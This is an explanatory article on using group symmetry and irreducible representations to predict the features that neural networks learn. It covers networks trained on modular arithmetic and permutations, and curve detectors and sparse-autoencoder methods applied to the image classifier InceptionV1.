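# Using symmetry to predict what neural networks learn, from modular addition to vision and language models

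## How symmetry predicted the features of networks trained on group tasks

Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute an output from an input. No engineer decides what the intermediate results, called activations, should mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out after training. They search the weights and activations for features, which are quantities in the activations that track something in the input, and for the algorithm that combines them. The work is slow in large part because they usually start without a list of candidates.

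For one family of small networks, researchers could use symmetry to list the features to look for. In 2023 researchers examined networks that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, and found that the networks represented the numbers as points on circles. The mathematics of a clock's symmetry singles out circles, and researchers then used the same mathematics to work out which features to look for in networks trained on less familiar problems. It is much less clear that this strategy works for networks that sort photographs or produce text, because their symmetry is approximate, partial or unknown. The small cases are worth working through in detail because symmetry determined less than one might hope even there, where everything is exact.

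### Groups and irreps

A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. The twelve rotations of a clock face by multiples of 30° are a group because one rotation followed by another is also a rotation in the set, and turning back undoes it. The six ways of rearranging three objects are also a group. The clock rotations give the same result in either order, so mathematicians call their group Abelian. The order of rearrangements can matter: swapping the first two places of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB.

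A group acts on a set when each member of the group moves the set's points, and composing two members gives the same movement as applying their movements in succession. The clock's rotations act on the twelve hours, but they can also act on the points of a plane or on a list of activations.

A calculation can respect a group in two ways, and addition on a clock shows both. If one number moves forward two hours and the other moves back two, the sum stays the same. This is invariance, which means that a quantity doesn't change when the input does. If only one number moves forward two hours, the sum also moves forward two hours. This is equivariance, which means that transforming the input changes the output by a corresponding fixed transformation.

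Networks work with lists of numbers and with matrices, so to find a group inside one it helps to write each of the group's transformations as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one transformation after the other. For the clock, we can use the 2-by-2 matrix that rotates a plane by 30° per hour. Rotating by 60° or 150° per hour also works, because twelve steps still end where they began. The frequency is the number of full turns in twelve hours, so 30° per hour is frequency 1 and 150° is frequency 5. Any way of writing the clock's rotations as real matrices splits, in suitable coordinates, into pieces that are either planar rotations at frequencies 1 to 5 or one of two kinds of single number. One kind is 1 for every rotation, and the other alternates between 1 and −1 from hour to hour. Pieces that can't be split further are called irreducible representations,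 or irreps. The entries of a planar rotation are a sine and a cosine of one frequency, a pair called a Fourier mode, so the irreps of the clock, and of any other cyclic group, are Fourier modes.

For three objects, start from the 3-by-3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. They all leave the direction (1, 1, 1) alone, and it splits off as a trivial piece. In the plane at right angles to it, the six rearrangements act as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, and that plane does not split further. The one remaining irrep is the sign, which assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. (In machine learning "representation" on its own means a network's internal activity; "irrep" keeps the mathematical sense apart.)

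Suppose a network's activations are equivariant, meaning that moving an input one hour forward always changes them by the same matrix. The matrices for different shifts then compose as the rotations do, so they must break up into irreps. Group theory therefore determines the possible parts before anyone looks inside the network. But any pattern over the twelve hours is a sum of Fourier modes, so saying that a network uses Fourier modes is informative only if someone shows that it uses just a few.

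### Adding 8 and 7 with circles

On a clock, 8 + 7 = 3. To get this from circles, give each number an angle of 30° per hour. The number 8 sits at 240°, with coordinates (−0.50, −0.87), and 7 sits at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.50). The angle-addition identities turn two such points into a third:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

With these numbers, the cosine is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The calculation doesn't need a separate step to check whether 15 is larger than 12, because angles repeat every 360°.

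A network also has to turn this point into an answer. It gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and picks the candidate with the highest score. A suitable score is cos(30° · (a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is right and less otherwise. By the same identities, this score is a fixed weighted sum of the two coordinates for each c, so the network's last layer can compute it.

With one circle, the right answer wins by only a small margin. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbours would score 0.998. To widen the margin, we can place the same numbers on a second circle with 90° per hour (frequency 3) and a third with 150° per hour (frequency 5), then add up the three scores. All three peak at the right answer, but a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on another, so its scores cancel.

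| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

### What the trained networks contained

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered this procedure from a small transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. Its attention layers move information between positions in the input, and its layers of neurons transform that information. The network received each number as a bare label, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those first,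 and got nearly all the others right only after roughly 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

The evidence for circles is strong. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had any appreciable size in the network's embedding, the table of vectors with which it encodes its inputs. Later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of the cosine scores at those five explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues then found that deleting any one of the five from the logits clearly raised the loss, the error that training minimises, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

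Nanda and colleagues discovered the circles without having predicted them, and they describe the periodicity as surprising. The interpretation in terms of irreps came later, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which gives a procedure that should work for any finite group. The procedure encodes the inputs a and b as matrices of an irrep and multiplies them to get the matrix of the product ab. Then, for each candidate c, it multiplies that matrix by the matrix of c's inverse and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If c is correct, the result is the identity matrix, and no other matrix of the irrep has a larger trace. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so for modular addition the procedure reduces to the cosine scores above.

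Chughtai and colleagues' main test was the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, which has six irreps besides the trivial one. The network they analyzed used two of these, the sign and the "standard" irrep of 4-by-4 matrices, which is the five-object version of the triangle's plane. The embeddings occupied 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the entries of the 4-by-4 matrices and one for the sign. Traces from the two irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the loss fell when they kept only that part of the logits. They found the same pattern in networks trained on seven different groups, with four random starting points for each.

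Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to favour simple irreps over complex ones, but found only a loose tendency to do so. Over 50 runs on permutations of five objects, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often, the largest irrep never appeared, and the number of irreps in use varied from run to run. The researchers call this result weak universality. Group theory identifies one family of circuits that covers all the networks, but nobody can predict which members of the family a given network will contain.

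The prediction also depends on choosing the right group, and it can seem to fail with the wrong one. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime show nearly all Fourier frequencies at once, which for a while looked like a messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they look this way because the analysis uses the Fourier modes of addition on a multiplication task. The non-zero remainders form a cyclic group under multiplication. Modulo 7, for instance, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so multiplying the remainders amounts to adding their exponents. The embedding is sparse again in the Fourier modes of this multiplicative group.

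The same features seem to appear when the input takes a different form. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features, combined by the same trigonometric identities, in an image-generating model that adds numbers given as pictures. In the simplest setting, each number always has the same picture, so the input is less different from bare labels than it sounds.

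### The same features, different algorithms

The geometry hypothesis is that symmetry predicts how concepts are arranged in a network's activations, with numbers on circles, for example, and rearrangements as points in an irrep. The stronger algorithm hypothesis is that symmetry also predicts the computation that the network performs on that arrangement.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, separated the two on modular addition itself. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention frozen to a constant, so that the network could only add its two input vectors before passing the result to the neurons. In their two main examples, one of each kind, the numbers lay on circles. The network with ordinary attention used the procedure described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. This procedure requires multiplying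 coordinates together, which attention can do.

The frozen network used a different method, called the pizza. On the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 and 7 lies in the direction 225°, near the rim. The numbers 1 and 2 also sum to 3, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 45°. All pairs that sum to 3 have their midpoints on this one line through the centre, and each of the other sums has its own line. To find the sum, the network therefore only needs to identify the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. Ignoring which side of the centre the midpoint is on requires an absolute value. This is easy to compute with standard "ReLU" neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero.

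The pizza method can be distinguished from the clock method because it fails when the two inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 2, for example, is the centre, where all the lines cross, so it doesn't identify the sum. The method's scores therefore carry an additional factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where w is the angle per step, and this factor shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the frozen network to a single circle, the formula with this factor explained 99% of the variance in its logits, against 75% for the clock formula. A single circle got 32.8% of sums right and three circles together got 91.4%, so the network was using the other circles to handle pairs that one circle gets wrong.

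Changing a network's architecture could also change which algorithm it learned, even though the task and its symmetry stayed the same. As the strength of attention increased from zero, trained networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

One of their results also casts some doubt on the geometry hypothesis. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34.31% had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers roughly along a line or on a tangled three-dimensional curve. The test for circularity was strict, requiring the four main directions of variation in the embedding to match single Fourier modes to at least 99.5% on average. Many of the networks also had attention partly switched off. Chughtai and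 colleagues, who found irreps in every group they tried, used an easier test, measuring only how much of the embedding a few chosen irreps explained. The difference in tests may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in its review of this literature that simple one-layer networks without attention used roughly all the possible frequencies while transformers used far fewer, and that changing the training settings changed the circuits.

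Researchers still dispute which algorithm networks learn for rearrangements. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up of Chughtai and colleagues for five and six objects and found a different algorithm, based on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a group inside a group, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave the fifth in place. Its cosets are the equal-sized batches into which it divides the whole group. In this example there are five batches of 24, one for each place the fifth object can go.

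In the circuit that Stander and colleagues describe, a neuron can track whether two rearrangements of five objects, applied in turn, bring the fifth object to the first place. The first rearrangement puts this object in some place k, and the second moves whatever is in some place j to the first place, so the object ends up there exactly when j and k are the same. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on k, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on j, so its total input is zero exactly when the two match. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, but a partner neuron with all signs reversed outputs a positive number in those cases. The answers to 25 such yes-or-no questions, one for each object and place, identify any rearrangement of five objects. Stander and colleagues first noticed that one neuron's inputs were nearly constant on the cosets of a subgroup. They then found the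 same pattern in almost every other neuron and tested the circuit with causal experiments.

The two accounts agree more than the dispute suggests, at least on geometry. A quantity that depends only on where the fifth object goes, and averages to zero, lies wholly within the standard irrep, so an analysis by irreps would label the inputs of this coset neuron "standard". Chughtai and colleagues could also read the irrep matrices of the product ab off the neurons, but this would be expected on either account and so doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. The twenty-five answers about objects and places are the entries of the matrix for ab that shuffles five coordinates, and the standard irrep is a part of that matrix. Analysis by irreps identified the features correctly but left open how the network computes ab from a and b.

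In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later proposed another circuit, built around what they call a ρ-set, and used compact proofs to check explanations of this kind. Stander and colleagues concluded from their own work that it is very hard to be confident one has found the algorithm, even for a task this small and well understood.

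### A theorem about why irreps appear

None of this work explained why training should arrive at irreps. In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that it does, for one idealised network and any finite group. Each neuron in their network looks up one number for each of the two inputs, adds them, squares the sum, and adds a weighted copy of the result to the score of each candidate answer. They proved that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron's weights converge to a single non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate, while every other component fades away. If the irrep's matrices are larger than 1×1, the neuron's coefficients for that irrep converge to a rank-one matrix, which is the product of one column and one row. The neuron's input and output weights also become aligned.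 In modular addition, this means that the phase of the output wave equals the sum of the phases of the two input waves.

The assumptions are fairly heavy:

- The neurons square their input, where practical networks use functions such as ReLU.
- Training uses the complete table of answers. The theorem therefore has no bearing on sums outside the training set, and He and colleagues leave grokking as an open problem.
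- Training is a smooth flow instead of a series of steps, and it keeps the weight vectors at a fixed length.
- The network's outputs start out so small that a simpler loss can stand in for the real one. The bound on the resulting error holds only for a limited stretch of training.

To study whether the network answers correctly, He and colleagues analyze a second stage in which they freeze the irreps and let only the size of the outputs grow. This drives the loss to zero if the right answer already has the top score. They prove that it does for Abelian groups in which no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. This covers addition modulo 113 but not addition on a twelve-hour clock, which has an irrep that alternates between 1 and −1 and is therefore its own conjugate. For non-Abelian groups they have only experimental evidence. In the proven case, the neurons' contributions add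 up to a score of 2 above a common baseline for the right answer, a + b, and 1 above it for each of the wrong answers a + a and b + b.

The theorem also predicts that, for Abelian groups, a neuron whose phases are aligned from the start will learn whichever irrep was largest in its random starting weights. For rearrangements of four objects, He and colleagues observed that more neurons learned the higher-dimensional irreps, apparently because these begin with a larger share of the weights. In the 50 runs by Chughtai and colleagues, however, the highest-dimensional irrep never appeared. The two results may not conflict, because Chughtai and colleagues used ReLU neurons and a penalty on large weights, and they counted runs rather than neurons.

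Within those assumptions, this is about the best support available for the geometry hypothesis. He and colleagues also derive the algorithm for Abelian groups, but their derivation depends on the squaring neurons as much as on the group, as one would expect from the clock and pizza algorithms.

### Symmetry of the task, the data and the architecture

In these small networks, the task, the data and the architecture are all symmetric. The rule for adding hours treats every hour alike, each sum is equally likely to appear in training, and each number enters as a separate label, with an architecture that favours no label over another. Researchers can also build more symmetry into the architecture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests whether networks that must treat a + b and b + a identically skip the memorising phase. These symmetries are distinct from those among a network's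 own weights, such as the freedom to swap two neurons along with their connections without changing any output.

When all three symmetries coincide, it is impossible to tell which of them produced the circles. In larger networks, they differ. For example, the circle of months found in language models is hard to attribute to a task, since those models train on text and not on a table of month sums. Finding a circle also wouldn't establish how a model computes with months, or how it does the base-10 addition that researchers have studied in Llama, Meta's family of language models. In image classifiers, the symmetries differ in another way. The wiring usually treats all positions in a picture alike, but not all angles, so a network that handles tilted and upright edges the same way has learned to do so from photographs.

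## Curve detectors and other rotated features in the image classifier InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a network from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and kinds of vehicle. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is a weak classifier by current standards, but interpretability researchers have studied it repeatedly, and a few of its neurons are among the most closely examined in any network.

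The network is convolutional, so it applies each neuron, with the same weights, to a small patch at every position in the picture. If the picture shifts to the right, the activations shift to the right too, apart from small effects of downsampling. The architecture guarantees this equivariance to shifts but not to rotation, so to detect both horizontal and vertical edges, the network has to learn a separate neuron for each.

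### Families of transformed copies

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that training produces many neurons in InceptionV1 that detect the same feature as other neurons, except for a change in its angle, size, colour or handedness.

The best-known family consists of ten curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to arcs in a particular orientation across a wide range of radii, mostly regardless of colour, brightness and texture. If the detectors are exact rotated copies at equal spacing, turning the picture by a tenth of a turn around one position moves each of the ten activations at that position to the next detector in order of orientation. The family is then equivariant, because rotating the input rearranges the activations in a fixed way. The symmetry group is that of a clock with ten hours.

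The matrix that cyclically shifts ten numbers by one place contains every irrep of the cyclic group of order ten exactly once. Group theory is therefore less informative here than it was for modular addition, where the network of Nanda and colleagues used only a handful of the 56 possible frequencies. A ring of ten detectors can contain all of its frequencies, and the amount of each depends on how sharply a single detector responds to its preferred angle, which the symmetry doesn't determine.

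Symmetry rules out some frequencies when a feature looks the same after less than a full turn. A line rotated by 180° is the same line, so a family of line detectors repeats after half a turn, and its responses can contain only even frequencies. Olah and colleagues also mention detectors for hatched textures that repeat after 90°, so their responses can contain only frequencies that are multiples of four.

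Colour behaves like a second angle, because hues can be arranged around a wheel. Some units respond to one hue at the centre of a patch and the opposite hue around it, and the network contains versions of these for different hues. Colour-contrast units, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and orientation. If a unit responds to orange on the left and blue on the right, rotating it by 180° has the same effect as moving both hues halfway around the colour wheel, since either change swaps the two colours. Ten hues and ten orientations would therefore give 50 different detectors rather than 100. In Fourier terms, the responses can contain only modes whose hue frequency and orientation frequency add up to an even number. This pattern would be hard to guess from looking at the neurons one at a time.

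Some other families fit the mathematics less well. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers, but there is a smallest and a largest size, whereas rotations wrap around. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts do form a group of two, since mirroring twice restores the original. Other pairs of neurons detect short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog head, or human and dog versions of the same feature, and no simple operation on a picture turns one version into the other. Olah and colleagues use the word equivariance for these as well, but acknowledge that the group-theory definition doesn't strictly cover them.

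Rotated copies dominate the early layers but are largely replaced by mirrored pairs in the middle layers. A likely reason is that edges and curves occur at every angle in photographs, while dogs are usually upright and face left about as often as right.

### How the weights turn with the features

In a convolutional network, the connection from one neuron to another has a separate weight for each position in a small window, so we can draw it as a picture of positive and negative weights. When Olah and colleagues lined up the connections for a family of features that are rotated copies of one another, the pictures rotated along with the features.

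The simplest case is a circuit that builds oriented features out of unoriented ones. High-low frequency detectors, described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which is a useful cue to the edge of an object. Their inputs are two combinations of neurons, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth texture, regardless of orientation. Each detector has positive weights on the fine-texture inputs on one side of the window and on the smooth-texture inputs on the other. The detector for the next orientation has the same two weight patterns, rotated by the angle between the two orientations.

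A circuit can also turn oriented features back into unoriented ones. For example, a unit that responds to a green spot surrounded by purple can be built from green-purple contrast detectors of every orientation. Each detector has a positive weight at the part of the rim where its orientation fits. Green changes to purple from left to right at the right-hand rim, and from bottom to top at the top. Rotating the picture shifts each detector's contribution to the next orientation but leaves the total unchanged. The weights form the same pattern as in the high-low circuit, with inputs and outputs exchanged. InceptionV1 builds circle detectors out of curve detectors in a similar way. Olah and colleagues found this arrangement in three successive steps of the network, with larger curves each time. The first step produces detectors for small circles, the second for medium-sized "evolutes", whose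 curves face away from the middle, and the third for large versions of both.

When a connection joins two oriented features, its weight depends only on the angle between them. Olah and colleagues examined four curve detectors, spaced 90° apart, in each of two layers. The earlier detector with the same orientation excites a later detector, and the one with the opposite orientation inhibits it, in both cases along the curve's tangent. Rotating both detectors together leaves the weight unchanged, so W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), where W is the weight from one neuron to another and T is a rotation applied to both. If the symmetry is exact, four of the sixteen connections between the two sets determine the rest.

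Engineers impose the same equation when they design a network to respect rotation. InceptionV1 satisfies it only approximately. Olah and colleagues say they chose neurons with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easy to see. Some colour units, for example, respond to a range of hues from yellow to red, so their weights are more complicated.

The equation saves a lot of work, but it doesn't determine what the four remaining connections are. It would hold equally well in a network whose curve detectors inhibited later detectors of the same orientation. So in this circuit, symmetry predicts how the algorithm repeats, but we have to read the weights to learn what the algorithm is.

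### Testing the curve family

Researchers looking at pictures of neurons could easily see families that don't exist. The most direct check is to rotate pictures that excite one curve detector and record how all ten detectors respond. Members of the same team did this in a separate study of the curve family. Each detector's response peaked around its preferred orientation, and as one detector's response fell, the next one's rose. They then drew artificial curves so that they could vary orientation and radius separately. The best of these raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Photographs of curves more than 45° away from the preferred orientation pushed one closely studied detector far below the level at which it fires.

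These results support the claim that the neurons are rotated copies of one feature. The claim holds only approximately, because barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from InceptionV1's weights how it builds curves from lines and edges. To test this algorithm, they implemented it by hand in a new network, using a short program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying any values from the trained network. On drawn curves, the artificial curve neurons approximated the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations, but they were not robust to colours and textures. This is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the tuning, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 does nothing else, since the natural neurons also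 handle the colours and textures of real photographs.

The remaining test used a network with the symmetry built in. Olah and colleagues trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be insensitive to rotation. They made no effort to tune it, and its accuracy on new pictures was, in their word, "abysmal". In the layer corresponding to mixed3b they nevertheless found counterparts to several of InceptionV1's families:

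- curve detectors,
- detectors for the boundaries of objects,
- detectors for sharp curves that stick out, which they call divots, and
- detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction.

They regard this as a successful prediction, and in one respect it is. The design didn't determine which features the network would copy, and it copied familiar ones. But that prediction came from having studied InceptionV1, not from group theory, which would have allowed any feature. Finding 16 copies of each feature is not evidence, because the design required them. The match also seems to rest on comparing pictures of neurons by eye, with no measure of how many families failed to reappear.

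### Gaps in the circle

Ten curve detectors related by an exact group of rotations would be spaced every 36°, but the ten in InceptionV1 are spaced less regularly. A plot of their responses around a circle has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. None of the other neurons seemed to be a detector for a missing orientation. The nearest candidates were "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and partly cover the gaps.

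One explanation is that the network has the missing features but stores them as combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Superposition would also account for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding these combinations of neurons. It learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

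Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of the network, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet picture. The SAE for mixed3b had eight times as many features as the neurons it covered. Gorton tested these features on the same kind of drawn curves that the earlier team had used on neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations in several of the gaps between them.

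The SAE also split one of the double-curve neurons, mainly into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features. The double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew, as one would expect if Gorton was right.

This is the clearest case in InceptionV1 of symmetry predicting features that researchers had not yet found. The known curve detectors left gaps in the circle of orientations, and four years later a method that had no information about rotation found features in those gaps. But Gorton presents the work as a very early report of examples and doesn't try to show how general they are. The SAE for mixed3b covered only one of the layer's parallel branches, and later experiments showed that features spread across branches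 much more than Gorton had assumed. An SAE could also divide a continuous range of orientations into as many features as its dictionary allows. If so, a new feature in a gap wouldn't mean that the network has a separate detector there.

### One block for the whole circle

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) argues that InceptionV1 represents the orientation of a curve as one continuous loop in activation space, and that SAEs cut this loop into pieces.

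Training penalises an SAE for every active direction. Locating a point on a circle takes at least two coordinates, so an SAE that represented the circle faithfully would need two active directions for a single concept. It can reduce the penalty by giving each short arc its own direction and using roughly one at a time. The resulting features each respond to a narrow range of orientations, whether or not the network divides the circle this way.

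Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizer therefore groups the directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks. When a block is active, the activation can lie anywhere in the space that its directions span. On artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, the method's three versions recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, while a standard SAE recovered about 53%. The shapes were built to fit the method's assumptions, so this test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. In DINOv3, a recent vision model, the average block used two to four dimensions even when it had 16 available.

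For the curves in InceptionV1, they used blocks of 16 dimensions and correctly predicted that a single block would cover all the orientations. The method uses no information about rotation, unlike group crosscoders, which start from a chosen list of transformations. The prediction came from their theory of sparsity, but the result also fits the geometry hypothesis, which would lead one to expect a single concept with circular symmetry to be arranged in a closed loop.

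The loop is more complicated than a circle. Fel and colleagues drew curves at 1,800 orientations, recorded the block's contribution at each one, and split the resulting loop into Fourier harmonics. The first harmonic goes around once as the drawn curve makes a full turn, the second goes around twice, and so on. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

Any closed path can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding them in the network's response requires a control. Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then fell to 0.04% each, so noise can't explain the measured values.

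This control does not rule out another explanation, that the network has only a ring of identical detectors, each with a bump-shaped response to orientation. Such a ring automatically has higher harmonics because a bump is not a pure sine wave. If each bump has the shape of a normal curve with standard deviation s, in radians, the variance at harmonic k is proportional to exp(−k²s²). The last row of the table gives the shares of variance for a standard deviation of 20°, chosen to fit the raw response.

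| Percentage of variance at each harmonic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw response to drawn curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| The block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic plus matched noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ring of identical bumps (calculated) | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |

The fit to the raw response is close for a formula with one adjustable number. The harmonics are real, but most of their size seems to follow from the bumps that researchers measured in 2020, so it may be more accurate to call them a second description of the same tuned neurons. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, instead describe the harmonics as a previously undocumented property and as symmetries that the model has learned.

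The same doubt applies to the explanation of the families that repeat after 180°. Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons read from the second harmonic, which has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°. A neuron that did so would have two opposite peaks. But these families appear to detect lines and edges, and Olah and colleagues had already attributed the repetition to the symmetry of the features themselves. A line detector has to repeat after 180° whether or not the network contains any curve detectors. InceptionV1 also builds its curve detectors out of line and edge detectors, so the early line detectors can't get their symmetry from the curve block. Tracing the weights between the block and particular neurons would show whether some later ones do.

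The division into separate detectors is plausibly an artefact for SAE features, since researchers choose the dictionary size and the penalty, but not for the ten neurons. InceptionV1 applies its ReLU function to each neuron separately, so the division of the circle into ten overlapping pieces is part of the network's own computation. The continuous loop describes well where the activations lie, but the next layer receives ten separate numbers.

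### Irregular members

The curve detectors have no exact rotational symmetry. Exact symmetry under a group of rotations would require every rotation in the group to map the set of detectors onto itself, so a single missing or misshapen copy would break it. The detectors are unevenly spaced, and Olah and colleagues warn that, in such families generally, one member may have slightly different wiring or a small exception of its own. Someone who studied one detector and assumed that the other nine were perfect copies would miss these differences.

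The irregularities also change from layer to layer. In the two layers before mixed3b, curve detectors respond strongly to their preferred orientation and weakly to the opposite one, an effect the team called an echo. The echoes are gone in mixed3b. One layer later, a neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, although it at first seems to detect upward-facing curves, with unexplained responses at two other angles. Rotated copies of such a neuron would be of little use, because people rarely photograph cups upside down.

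Researchers first found the families without using symmetry. One of them noticed in 2018 that the curve detectors belonged together, and the account in terms of groups came later. Olah and colleagues say that identifying a family still takes a lot of work examining neurons one by one. Symmetry becomes useful only after several members are known, when it suggests what the other members should look like and how their weights should be arranged.

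Exact rotational symmetry would be surprising in a network trained on photographs. Photographers usually hold their cameras level, and buildings, horizons and standing figures make horizontal and vertical lines more common than diagonal ones. Training on such pictures encourages a network to detect edges and curves at every angle, but not equally well at each. Researchers have since measured how close many other image networks come to rotational symmetry.

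## Feature-finding methods that are told the symmetry

Researchers had to find several curve detectors by hand before symmetry became useful. Two later methods use symmetry from the start. A researcher chooses a group of transformations, such as rotations by 90°, and searches for features in the network's responses to transformed versions of each picture. Both methods are variants of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which an encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature strengths (the code, mostly zeros) and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the code.

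### Group crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained to find features shared by several sets of activations, for example from different layers of a network. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used transformed versions of one picture in place of the layers. Each ImageNet photograph had 32 versions, consisting of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and their mirror images. Gorton recorded activations from InceptionV1's layer mixed3b at ten positions per photograph, favouring positions with strong activations, and followed each position as the picture turned.

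Write x₀ for the activations at one position in the untransformed picture, and x for the activations from all 32 versions joined end to end. The group crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖wᵢ‖

Here f is the code, and wᵢ, the i-th column of W_d, is the dictionary vector of feature i. The first term is the error in predicting all 32 responses. The second term, weighted by λ, is the usual SAE penalty on active features.

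The encoder receives only x₀, so the crosscoder has to predict from the upright picture how the layer would respond to the other 31 versions. It can do this if its features represent patterns in the picture, since a pattern determines what its rotated and mirrored versions look like.

If the layer has n neurons, each dictionary vector has 32n entries, which form 32 blocks, one for each version. Number the rotation blocks from 0 to 15 and take a feature for some curve. Block 0 holds the layer's response to that curve, and block 4 holds its response to the same curve after a 90° turn. Another feature, for a curve that already sits at 90° to the first, has this second response in its block 0. Shifting the blocks by four places therefore makes the two vectors match. For mirror images, Gorton swaps the rotation and reflection halves of the vector and reverses the order within the new reflection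 half, because a mirrored picture turns the other way. The similarity of two features is then the highest cosine similarity that any of the 32 permutations gives. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

Comparing the blocks within a single vector shows the feature's own symmetry. Gorton did this for three features of decreasing curvature. A curve feature's blocks matched again only after a 360° rotation, but a line feature's blocks also matched after 180°, so block 0 resembled block 8. Olah and colleagues had worked out this difference from the neurons. With the group crosscoder, researchers can read it off a plot for every feature in the dictionary.

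Gorton also drew a map of the features that places similar ones close together. The features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families earlier researchers had proposed for this layer. One cluster contained divots and corners, ranging from angular to curved. A similar map of an ordinary SAE's features showed some order within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear.

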